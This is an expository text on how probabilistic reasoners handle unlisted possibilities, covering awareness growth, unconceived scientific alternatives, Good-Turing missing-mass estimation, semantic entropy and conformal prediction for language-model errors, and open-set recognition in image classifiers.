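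A defender of the rule could split this into two steps, saying that the man first becomes aware of the party and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, because the man receives no further evidence.

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) presents a harder case. Someone is about to toss a fair British ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads 50 percent and the lion 50 percent. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If Stonehenge gets 10 percent and the ratio between heads and the lion stays the same, heads and the lion each fall to 45 percent. Tails, which now includes both designs, rises to 55 percent even though the coin is fair. Heads should stay at 50 percent, and the lion should drop to 40 percent.

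In Mahtani's companion case, you hear singing from the shower in a flat where, as far as you know, only Bob and his landlord live, and you give each a 50 percent probability of being the singer. You then realize there might be a second tenant. Here it seems right to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord equally, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. The starting probabilities have the same structure in both cases, but the right revisions differ. Mahtani concludes that the revision must also depend on something besides the probabilities of the options a person was aware of, such as her background attitudes to the one she had not thought of.

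The same question arises for the web service, because the agent's list of labels and percentages doesn't define "network". If the label covers any failure to connect, it includes expired certificates, and their probability should come out of the network share. If it covers only dropped connections, the probability should come from the catch-all.

Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by separating the change in what a person can consider from the change in her probabilities, and argues that a theory of the first must come before any rule for the second. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all makes sense from the agent's own point of view, because "everything else" seems to require a grasp of the full set of possibilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism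 against the charge that catch-alls are defective. Keeping the old ratios is still a sensible default for an agent when the new cause is separate from the old ones and is not evidence for or against them.

### What the history of science suggests about the reserve

The 10 percent reserve in these calculations was arbitrary. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has an argument that bears on its size, at least for fundamental scientific theories. He made it at length in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) and summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. It has four premises:

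1. Scientists often come to accept a fundamental theory by elimination, ruling out its rivals and keeping what is left.
2. Elimination is reliable only if the scientists have considered all the likely alternatives.
3. In the past, they repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of the day supported just as well, and that later scientists adopted.
4. Scientists today are probably no better at conceiving of such alternatives.

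It follows that today's fundamental theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of. A Bayesian should therefore reserve a lot of probability for them. The second premise is close to a question from the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone can dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable. A University of Pittsburgh handout, *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (2022), quotes the question. For the third premise, Stanford cites the sequence from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. While each theory was dominant, the available evidence also supported its successors, which nobody had yet conceived.

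Mercury's orbit is a good test of the third premise. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, also advances by about 43 arcseconds per century (a little over a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier announced this discrepancy in 1859, and astronomers looked for another unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but never found one. The anomaly had no satisfactory explanation until 1915, when Einstein accounted for it with general relativity, which replaced Newton's gravitational force with the curvature of spacetime.

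Astronomers therefore had the crucial observation for more than half a century before anyone thought of the theory that explained it. A catch-all hypothesis would have helped them little. An astronomer in 1880 who put 10 percent on "something other than Newton's theory" could not have said whether that hypothesis predicted an extra 43 arcseconds, 10 or none. Still, astronomers did learn from the failed searches for Vulcan that something was wrong, and Newton's theory remained accurate enough for almost all their other work.

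*Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) reports that Juha Saatsi thinks Stanford's argument adds little to the older worries that evidence can fit several theories and that many successful theories have turned out false. Replying earlier to a related argument, Philip Kitcher said that a merely possible rival is no reason for doubt and that sceptics should produce a real one. Stanford answers that the historical record makes unconceived rivals probable, not just possible.

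In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff considers the objection that individual scientists may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole does not. He finds two replies to this objection inadequate and argues that Stanford has not shown that currently accepted theories have plausible unconceived rivals. This challenges the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to test. The objection about individuals doesn't apply to Mercury's case, however, because the whole community lacked general relativity for decades.

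Stanford accepts that elimination often works in everyday matters, where people know the likely alternatives. Server faults are closer to these cases than to fundamental physics. Many engineers know that certificates expire, so the agent omitted a cause that others could have supplied. Stanford's argument therefore gives the agent little reason to reserve a large probability for unstated causes, and consulting another engineer's list would probably help more.

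### What a failed search is worth

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, give a reason to reserve less probability for unstated hypotheses. If scientists have looked hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, that may be evidence that few alternatives exist, which makes the theory more likely to be right. In a simplified version, let r be the probability that the search would have found a serious alternative if there were one. Finding none then multiplies the odds that there is no serious alternative by 1/(1 − r), so the evidence is stronger when the search was more likely to find one.

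Let r be the probability that a search would find an alternative if one existed. If r is 0.9, a failed search raises the odds that no alternative exists tenfold, so an even chance becomes 91 percent. If r is 0.05, an even chance becomes only 51 percent. The search fails in the same way in both cases, so we can't infer r from the failure. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger allow for this by including the difficulty of the problem as a separate reason why scientists might find nothing. They prove that under their assumptions the failure still raises the theory's probability, though not necessarily by much. An agent that runs 20 times with a 0.0001 chance of naming the certificate each time has an r of about 0.002, so its failure to name the certificate is almost no evidence.

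The dispute matters in fundamental physics, where experiments can take decades. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argues that the difficulty of finding promising alternatives to string theory, a proposed account of all the fundamental forces, gives physicists some reason to trust it. He does not claim that this could replace experimental tests. Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, points out that a theory may win because it received more attention before physicists had time to discover its competitors' strengths. He wants physicists to develop alternatives in enough detail to compare them with the favored theory. Doing so raises r in the simplified formula, so a later failure to find a rival would be some evidence for the favored theory.

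Supersymmetry shows how hard it is to judge arguments from a lack of alternatives by their results. The theory pairs every known particle with a heavier partner, and many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of these partners. It has found none, up to masses of roughly 0.5 TeV for partners that interact weakly and 3 TeV for those that interact strongly (a TeV is about a thousand times the mass of a proton). Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, calculate that this should reduce an optimist's confidence only moderately and leave a pessimist's nearly unchanged. The optimists had relied on indirect evidence, such as dark matter, as well as on a lack of alternatives, so the case doesn't cleanly test that kind of argument.

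### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A more ambitious proposal is to give some prior probability to every hypothesis a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff described such a prior in 1964. It gives a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs get more weight but none gets zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this universal prior essentially solves the problem of how to learn from experience. In principle, it supplies the prior and the likelihood that the catch-all lacks, because every hypothesis has a weight and is a program that generates predictions. If the process behind the data is computable, the total expected squared error of the predictions stays finite over an endless sequence of observations. The bound is proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the process.

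No computer can carry out the full calculation. Some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so a usable version has to limit the programs' running time. It must also limit their length. There are about 2 × 10^15 programs of up to 50 bits, and testing a billion of them per second would take 26 days. At the same rate, testing all programs of up to 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, would take 80 trillion years.

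Practical approximations therefore use a smaller family of hypotheses. Context-tree weighting, which Rathmanner and Hutter discuss, averages over models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of earlier ones. If the limit is 20 symbols and the true process copies the symbol from 30 places earlier, the correct model is outside the family and has a prior of zero. The universal prior gives coherent probabilities to all computable hypotheses, but anyone who can check only some of them still faces the missing-option problem. Adding a catch-all for the rest brings back the problem of the two missing numbers.

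### How people treat "all other problems"

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. The researchers showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to divide 100 such failures among its branches. One group saw six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

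| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | removed |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 34% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | removed |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5% | removed | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | | 47% | 61% |

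If people had noticed the gaps, they would have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems", raising that category from 8 to 47 percent in the first pruned tree. It rose only to 14 percent. People gave most of the missing share to the branches that remained, much as dividing by the total in Bayes' rule spreads all the probability over the listed hypotheses. Experienced car mechanics made a similar mistake, giving causes outside the battery, the fuel system and the engine about 22 percent when the tree didn't name them and about 44 percent when it did.

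Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained such results in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually judge a description to be more probable when it spells out what it includes, because the details remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one study, people put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58 percent. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22, 18 and 33 percent, a total of 73 percent. On this account, people give a catch-all hypothesis too little probability because its description brings so little to mind.

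Edward Hirt and John Castellan later argued, in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988), that people may reasonably broaden the remaining branches to cover some of the missing causes, for example by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. To that extent, the figures in the last row of the table are too high. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), found that people tend to start from an equal split across the categories they see and then adjust too little. An equal split would give "all other problems" 14 percent in the full tree and 25 percent in a pruned one, so this tendency could slightly raise the probability people assign to that category even if they never noticed that anything was missing.

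Spelling out a category doesn't always raise the probability people assign to it. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming unusual examples could lower it, apparently because people then focused on those examples and neglected the common ones. Listing a few far-fetched causes might therefore make the rest of the catch-all look less likely than it is.

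### A consciousness model without a "Theory X"

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, had to decide whether to include a catch-all when estimating how likely it is that an AI system is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. Their model includes 13 "stances", which are scientific theories or looser views about what consciousness depends on. For each stance, the model updates a prior using those of its 206 indicators that are relevant under that stance, such as whether the system keeps a representation of itself. It then averages the results, weighting each stance by how plausible a panel of 13 experts found it. For language models available in 2024, the combined evidence was against consciousness, with a likelihood ratio of 0.433, which cuts the odds by a little more than half.

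Averaging in this way treats the 13 stances as if they covered every possibility. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that the model omits several existing views, including panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. They find it more troubling that the correct theory may be one nobody has developed. They considered reserving some weight for an "Unknown Theory X" but decided against it because they knew neither what prior to give it nor what it would predict about any system. The web service agent lacked the same two numbers. If the listed stances averaged 10 percent and Theory X had a weight of 20 percent, the overall figure could be anywhere from 8 to 28 percent, depending on what Theory X implied.

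They also suggest that the model's more general stances may already cover many undiscovered theories. Someone who doesn't know what consciousness requires might fall back on similarity to living things, which one stance measures. But a reader who let biological similarity stand in for Theory X would reach a different conclusion from one who chose complex thinking. The 2024 language models had some of their lowest scores on biological similarity and their highest on the stances that emphasise complex thinking and resemblance to a person, while chickens showed roughly the reverse pattern.

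In a footnote, Shiller and colleagues also mention the possibility of generating a random Theory X each time the model runs, by choosing some of the model's existing features and giving each a random weight. This would show how much the result depends on the particular 13 stances, but it would not cover a theory based on a feature the model doesn't include. They suggest that readers who think the current stances cover little of what is possible use the results for individual stances and remain agnostic about the average.

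## Estimating the chance that the answer has not been sampled

If an agent can answer the same question many times, an engineer can estimate part of the catch-all's probability by counting the answers. Once new answers rarely turn up, the agent has probably given most of the answers it is likely to give. The total probability of the answers not yet seen is called the missing mass, and the Good-Turing method estimates it. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

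### Counting the answers that appear once

Suppose the engineer runs the agent 21 times and sets one answer aside at random. None of the other 20 runs gave that answer only if it appears once among all 21. The chance of setting aside a new answer is therefore the number of answers that appear once, divided by 21. Because the runs are independent, setting one aside at random is equivalent to making 20 runs and then one more. So the share of runs whose answer appears only once estimates the missing mass, which is the chance that the next run will give a new answer.

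The algebra leads to the same place. Let p_y be the probability that a run gives answer y. All t runs miss y with probability (1 − p_y)^t, so the expected missing mass after t runs is

Σ p_y (1 − p_y)^t.

In t + 1 runs, y appears exactly once with probability (t + 1) p_y (1 − p_y)^t, since any of the runs could be the one that gives it. Summing this over all answers and dividing by t + 1 gives the sum above. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, states this identity and notes that the usual estimate is off by one run, because it divides the number of answers seen exactly once in t runs by t. The error matters mainly when there have been few runs. After one run, the estimate is always 100 percent, because the only answer has appeared once.

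Now suppose that 20 runs return memory as the cause 14 times, the network 3 times, and the release, a full disk and a wrong password once each. Three of the 20 answers appear only once, so the chance that the next run returns a new cause is roughly 3/20, or 15 percent, though the new cause may be wrong too.

If all 20 runs give memory as the cause, no answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even if the actual cause is an expired certificate. The calculation uses only the agent's answers, so it can only estimate how much of the agent's own distribution the sample has missed. If the agent names the certificate in one run out of a million, the certificate adds only a millionth to that missing mass, however likely it is to be the real cause.

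### What twenty runs can show

The estimate depends on a handful of rare answers, which makes it noisy. If one of the 14 runs that blamed memory had named the full disk instead, the estimate would have been 0.10 rather than 0.15. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, quote a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate from N samples is within

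1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass. At 95 percent confidence, this margin is about 0.05 for 10,000 samples and 0.16 for 1,000. For 20 samples it is 1.18, which guarantees nothing, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The formula covers the worst case, so typical errors are smaller.

In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which an open model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named Saudi Arabia eight times, Iran and Kuwait twice each, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq once each. The three answers that appeared once give an estimated missing mass of 3/15, or 0.20. The researchers compare this with a true missing mass of 0.21, but they assumed that figure, so the example only illustrates the method. They also propose a correction that pulls unstable estimates toward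 0.5. In 360 experiments on artificial distributions and word counts, it improved stability most when samples were small and consisted largely of answers that appeared once. However, the correction shrinks the log-odds of the original estimate, so an estimate of zero stays at zero because its log-odds are minus infinity.

The count also depends on which answers the engineer treats as the same. "Expired certificate" and "the certificate ran out yesterday" should count as one answer that appeared twice. A program that compares the exact wording would count them as two answers that each appeared once, and so overestimate the missing mass.

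### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and colleagues apply the same count to facts in a model's training data that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once estimates the chance that a new question concerns a fact the training data never contained. Any date the model gives in answer to such a question is a guess. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, to give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthday facts.

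Their theorem makes some deductions from that figure. With at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers. With s at 0.2, 100 million training examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least about 18 percent. With only 10,000 examples the bound falls below zero and is uninformative.

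The result doesn't make such errors inevitable in finished products. A system could answer "I don't know" whenever a fact is not in its database, though the theorem implies that it would then be miscalibrated in the sense of δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach models to answer this way because most benchmarks give no credit for saying "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" illustrates the problem with questions about its co-author Adam Kalai. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and none gave the real title or the right year. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate would have been 100 percent, a useful warning. A model's guesses about a fact it never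 learned tend to differ, and a user can see that they differ without knowing the answer.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Semantic entropy, which became a standard way to detect such guesses, measures how far a model's answers scatter after grouping them by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers to a question. A language model, or a smaller model trained to compare sentences, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups,

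H = −Σ p_g log₂ p_g,

where p_g is the share of probability in group g. The 20 diagnoses above, split 14, 3, 1, 1 and 1, have an entropy of 1.42 bits. Twenty identical diagnoses have an entropy of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer and 0.698 for a method that has the model judge whether its answer is true. Semantic entropy can still flag a correct answer as doubtful if it groups answers wrongly. Asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just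 1998, and the method wrongly put these in separate groups.

They designed the method for what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the correct protein mutation in one run and a wrong one in the next. They say the method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

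### When every run gives the same wrong answer

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied those consistent errors separately in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They looked for questions on which a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning as that answer, so no sample contained the right answer. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for errors that didn't. It could hardly have done better on the consistent errors, because a unanimous wrong answer has an entropy of zero, which at best ties with the entropy of a right answer.

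As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Disagreement therefore reveals a smaller share of larger models' errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58.

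Reasoning before answering can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, leaving their weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent, and the number of distinct answers over the whole test fell from 522 to 339. Reasoning also made errors rarer overall, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37 to 14 percent. But any method that estimates uncertainty from disagreement will tend to give the remaining errors lower uncertainty estimates.

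A second model can help detect consistent errors that further runs of the first model would not reveal. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6 percent. Tan and colleagues used this low overlap by having another model read the answer and training a classifier on that model's activations. Combining this classifier with one trained on Llama 3.1 8B's own activations raised the AUROC for detecting consistent errors on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though the training questions came from a different dataset. An engineer could more simply compare the answers of two models, although they will sometimes share a misconception.

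### Counting unseen meanings and sampling more widely

Other researchers have improved the estimates for questions on which answers do vary. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that semantic entropy from a few samples is usually too low because it ignores meanings that have not appeared. If the second most common meaning is half as common as the first, the third a third as common and so on, ten samples are likely to miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four. They borrow a remedy from ecologists, who estimate how many species a survey has missed and whose methods include capture-recapture. If n samples contain k meanings, f of which appear once, the Good-Turing estimate of the total number is

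k × n / (n − f).

For the 20 diagnoses, this gives 5 × 20/17, or about 5.9 causes. The full method combines this with a measure of how strongly the answers imply one another. On biomedical questions, it cut the squared error in the entropy estimate by more than half for all five models tested. But the error was measured against the entropy of 100 samples from the same model, so greater accuracy here means a better estimate of the model's own distribution of answers. When no answer appears exactly once, the formula returns k, so if all 20 runs give memory as the cause, the estimate is still one meaning.

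A more accurate count of meanings doesn't necessarily detect more errors. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate estimator of the number of meanings and compared its estimates with counts from 100 samples. With only five samples, its average error was 2.9 meanings, against 4.2 for simply counting those that had appeared, and it was the best of the methods at detecting wrong answers. With ten samples, its counts were still more accurate than those of simple methods, but plain entropy was slightly better at detecting errors (average AUROC 0.705 against 0.694).

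One can also change how the model generates answers instead of estimating what a sample has missed. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) found that 30 to 50 percent of samples were duplicates when answers were short. They use beam search, which builds several answers at once and keeps the most probable partial answers at each step, so the final answers are all distinct. It also gives each answer's probability directly, rather than estimating it from how often the answer is sampled.

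In one illustration from Fadeeva and colleagues, a model is asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, and all five random samples say Canberra. Beam search gives Canberra 90 percent and finds four other answers that share the remaining 10 percent, including Melbourne, the right one. The Good-Turing estimate from the random samples would have been zero, when the true missing mass was about 0.10. Beam search only lowers the model's confidence in Canberra from 100 to 90 percent, so a user who takes the most probable answer will still be wrong. Beam search can also miss answers. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that ten beam answers give a more accurate confidence score than ten random samples if the beam answers cover more than about 84 percent of the model's probability. About 23 percent of the trivia questions they checked met that condition, though beam search often did better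 even when the condition was not met.

In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho steer the model at each token by lowering the probability of continuations that would make the answer resemble an earlier one. This changes how often each answer appears, so they correct for it by weighting each answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the steered one. On four question-answering benchmarks, the method found more distinct meanings with the same number of samples.

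Suppose the agent names the certificate in one run out of 1,000 and steering raises that to one in 20. Twenty steered runs would have a 64 percent chance of finding it, compared with 2 percent for 20 ordinary runs. The weighting would then shrink the certificate's share to a fiftieth of its size, because the method is meant to measure the original model's uncertainty. An engineer looking for causes to check can ignore the weight and keep the candidate. But steering can't be relied on to find a cause that the agent would almost never name, because it starts from the agent's own probabilities.

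### How conformal prediction uses known answers

Conformal prediction uses questions whose answers are already known. It gives a set of answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Suppose the engineer has records of 99 past incidents and their causes. She runs the agent on each incident and scores the true cause as 1 minus the probability the agent gave it. She takes the 90th smallest score as her threshold. If it is 0.85, then for a new incident she keeps every cause to which the agent gives at least 15 percent. If the agent gives memory 70 percent, the network 20 and the release 10, the set contains memory and the network.

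The method assumes that the new incident is of the same kind as the old ones, so that the 100 incidents could equally well have come in any order. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. If it holds, the score of the new incident's true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold and the true cause is in the set. This works even if the agent's probabilities are inaccurate, though a worse agent needs larger sets.

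But the set can contain only causes the agent has named. If the true cause is missing from the agent's list in 40 percent of incidents, as in the example at the start, no threshold can produce sets that contain it more than 60 percent of the time. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, measured this ceiling with 50 samples per question, ten for each of five rewordings. The target was for prediction sets to contain the right answer on 90 percent of questions. Qwen3-8B produced the right answer at least once on 81 percent of the test questions from TriviaQA and 37 percent of those from SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Its prediction sets contained the right answer at exactly those rates. A model four times larger also reached only about 37 percent on SimpleQA.

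### Adding "everything else" to the set

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) removes the ceiling by adding a catch-all label, "everything else". A set with this label always counts as containing the truth, so including it every time would meet any target. The method is designed to include it as rarely as possible. A sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, "everything else" scores 2 minus the estimated missing mass, and the set includes whatever scores at or below a threshold. Since the label always scores at least 1, it enters a set only if the threshold is 1 or higher. As the threshold rises, the label enters first where the estimated missing mass is largest. With a threshold of 1.9, the set for the diagnoses split 14, 3, 1, 1 and 1 would include the label, because the estimated missing mass is 0.15 and the label scores 2 − 0.15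 = 1.85. The set for the unanimous diagnosis would not, because its estimated missing mass is 0 and the label scores 2.

The past incidents set that threshold. When the agent failed to name an incident's true cause, the right label was "everything else", which scores at least 1. If this happened often, the threshold rises above 1 and new sets include that label. The engineer learns from her records how often the agent's samples lack the right answer, which she couldn't learn from the samples alone. The argument about ranks still applies, so the guarantee holds even when the model's distribution of answers is very different from the truth.

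The guarantee can hold even when the sets are useless. If the agent was unanimous and wrong in ten or more of the 99 past incidents, at least ten scores equal 2, so the threshold is also 2 and every new set includes "everything else". We know from the past answers that unanimous errors are common, but we can't use the estimated missing mass to tell which new incidents they affect.

Noorani and colleagues also use the missing mass to decide when to stop sampling. One more run after the first t lowers the expected missing mass by

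Σ p_y² (1 − p_y)^t,

and 2D/t² estimates this fall, where D is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. The method continues as long as the estimated fall is large enough, with a cutoff that keeps the average number of runs within a budget. Questions on which new runs still uncover a lot therefore get more of them. In the oil example, two countries appeared twice in 15 runs, so the next run should lower the missing mass by about 0.018. In the example of the 20 diagnoses, no cause appeared exactly twice, so the estimated fall is zero even though the estimated missing mass is 0.15. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both estimates can be noisy when runs are very few.

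The experiments compared the full method with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, with the same label added to both. All three had the same target and the same average number of runs. Llama 3 8B identified shapes from drawing commands and answered questions about dates, and Mixtral 8x7B solved the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Task | Target | Sets with "everything else": CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Noorani and colleagues |
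|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

The new method met its target on all three tasks. On the mathematics problems, 95 percent of its sets counted as correct and 16 percent included the label, so about 79 percent contained the right answer without the label. The results varied a good deal with how the researchers divided the questions between calibration and testing. For mathematics, the standard deviation of the 16 percent figure was 14 percentage points.

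### Whether the label appears on the right questions

Azizi later tested how well such methods identify which questions have answers missing from the sample. The test covered 29 combinations of models and datasets, with 50 samples per question. It used Noorani and colleagues' scoring rule but not their stopping rule.

| Method | AUROC for a missing answer | Questions flagged | Flagged questions whose answer was missing |
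|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing estimate | 0.550 | 88% | 37% |
| Noorani and colleagues' scoring rule | not reported | 85% | 38% |
| Spread of answers within each rewording | 0.696 | 51% | 48% |
| Azizi's trained detector | 0.780 | 46% | 57% |

The Good-Turing estimate was barely better than guessing at this task. To reach the target of 90 percent, the first two methods flagged nearly every question and ended up at almost 99 percent, as one would expect if many wrong answers were nearly unanimous. Noorani and colleagues may have had better results because of their tasks, since mistakes in arithmetic probably vary more than mistaken beliefs about facts. Azizi's detector did better, but 43 percent of the questions it flagged had the right answer in the sample.

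Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict from the question, before any sampling, whether the right answer would appear. In the evaluations where this worked well enough to use, coverage averaged 74 percent on the questions it selected and 65 percent overall. Models also tended to fail to sample the right answer on the same questions. A classifier trained on one model's results predicted another's almost as well as its own, with an average AUROC of 0.78 against 0.80, but this comparison used the same questions for training and testing. A record of where other models have failed could therefore help an engineer decide when to distrust a unanimous answer.

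Even a guarantee that holds exactly is an average over similar questions. Suppose certificates cause 8 percent of incidents, and every answer the agent samples for those incidents blames memory. If its sets contain the true cause in 98 percent of the other incidents, they contain it about 90 percent of the time overall but never in a certificate incident. The guarantee also depends on new incidents resembling the old ones. If the company switches from one-year to one-month certificates, certificate failures will become more common, and the old threshold may no longer give 90 percent coverage. The same limits apply to robots that use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help.

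When a set includes "everything else", the engineer learns that the agent's list may be incomplete. Like any catch-all, though, that option doesn't indicate what to check next.

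## Open-set recognition and inputs that belong to no known class

Image classifiers face a simple form of the missing-option problem, because they choose from a list of answers fixed before training. A classifier trained on three kinds of animal will label any other animal as one of the three. Computer-vision researchers call the task of noticing such inputs open-set recognition. Some of their methods also suit a model that writes its own list of answers, but others require a fixed list.

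### How a raccoon becomes a dog

Suppose a neural network has learned to tell dogs, birds and frogs apart. For each photograph it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the scores v into probabilities:

P(class j) = e^(v_j) / Σ e^(v_i),

where the sum covers every class in the training data. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 100 percent over those classes, so nothing is left for any other animal. Now suppose the network receives a photograph of a raccoon, which it has never seen, and one of a typical dog.

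| Photograph | Dog score | Bird score | Frog score | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 97% |
| Typical dog | 12 | 8 | 7.5 | 97% |

The raccoon looks more like a dog than like a bird or a frog, so "dog" gets nearly all the probability. The real dog's scores are all 7 points higher, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so both photographs get the same 97 percent probability for "dog". A rule that rejects every image whose top probability is below 90 percent would still accept the raccoon.

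A classifier can assign an unfamiliar object to a class that the object doesn't resemble. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the problem its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). Some classes appear only in testing, and the classifier must either name a known class or label the input unknown. They argued that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a known class to an input far from any training example, and called the danger of doing so "open space risk".

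For a program that recognises only dogs, let f(x) be 1 if it labels input x a dog and 0 if it doesn't. Let O be the open space, meaning the region far from the known data, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training dogs. One way to define the risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

which is the share of all the space labelled "dog" that lies far from the data. Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 100, the training dogs lie between 40 and 50, and the birds and frogs lie below 40. The rule "anything above 40 is a dog" makes no training errors, but 50 of the 60 units it labels "dog" lie beyond the last dog, so the risk is 0.83. An upper limit at 55 still produces no training errors and cuts the risk to 5/15, or 0.33. Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier on this principle by adding a second boundary to a standard linear one.

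A program that never labels anything a dog has no open space risk, but it is useless. The full definition therefore minimises

R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

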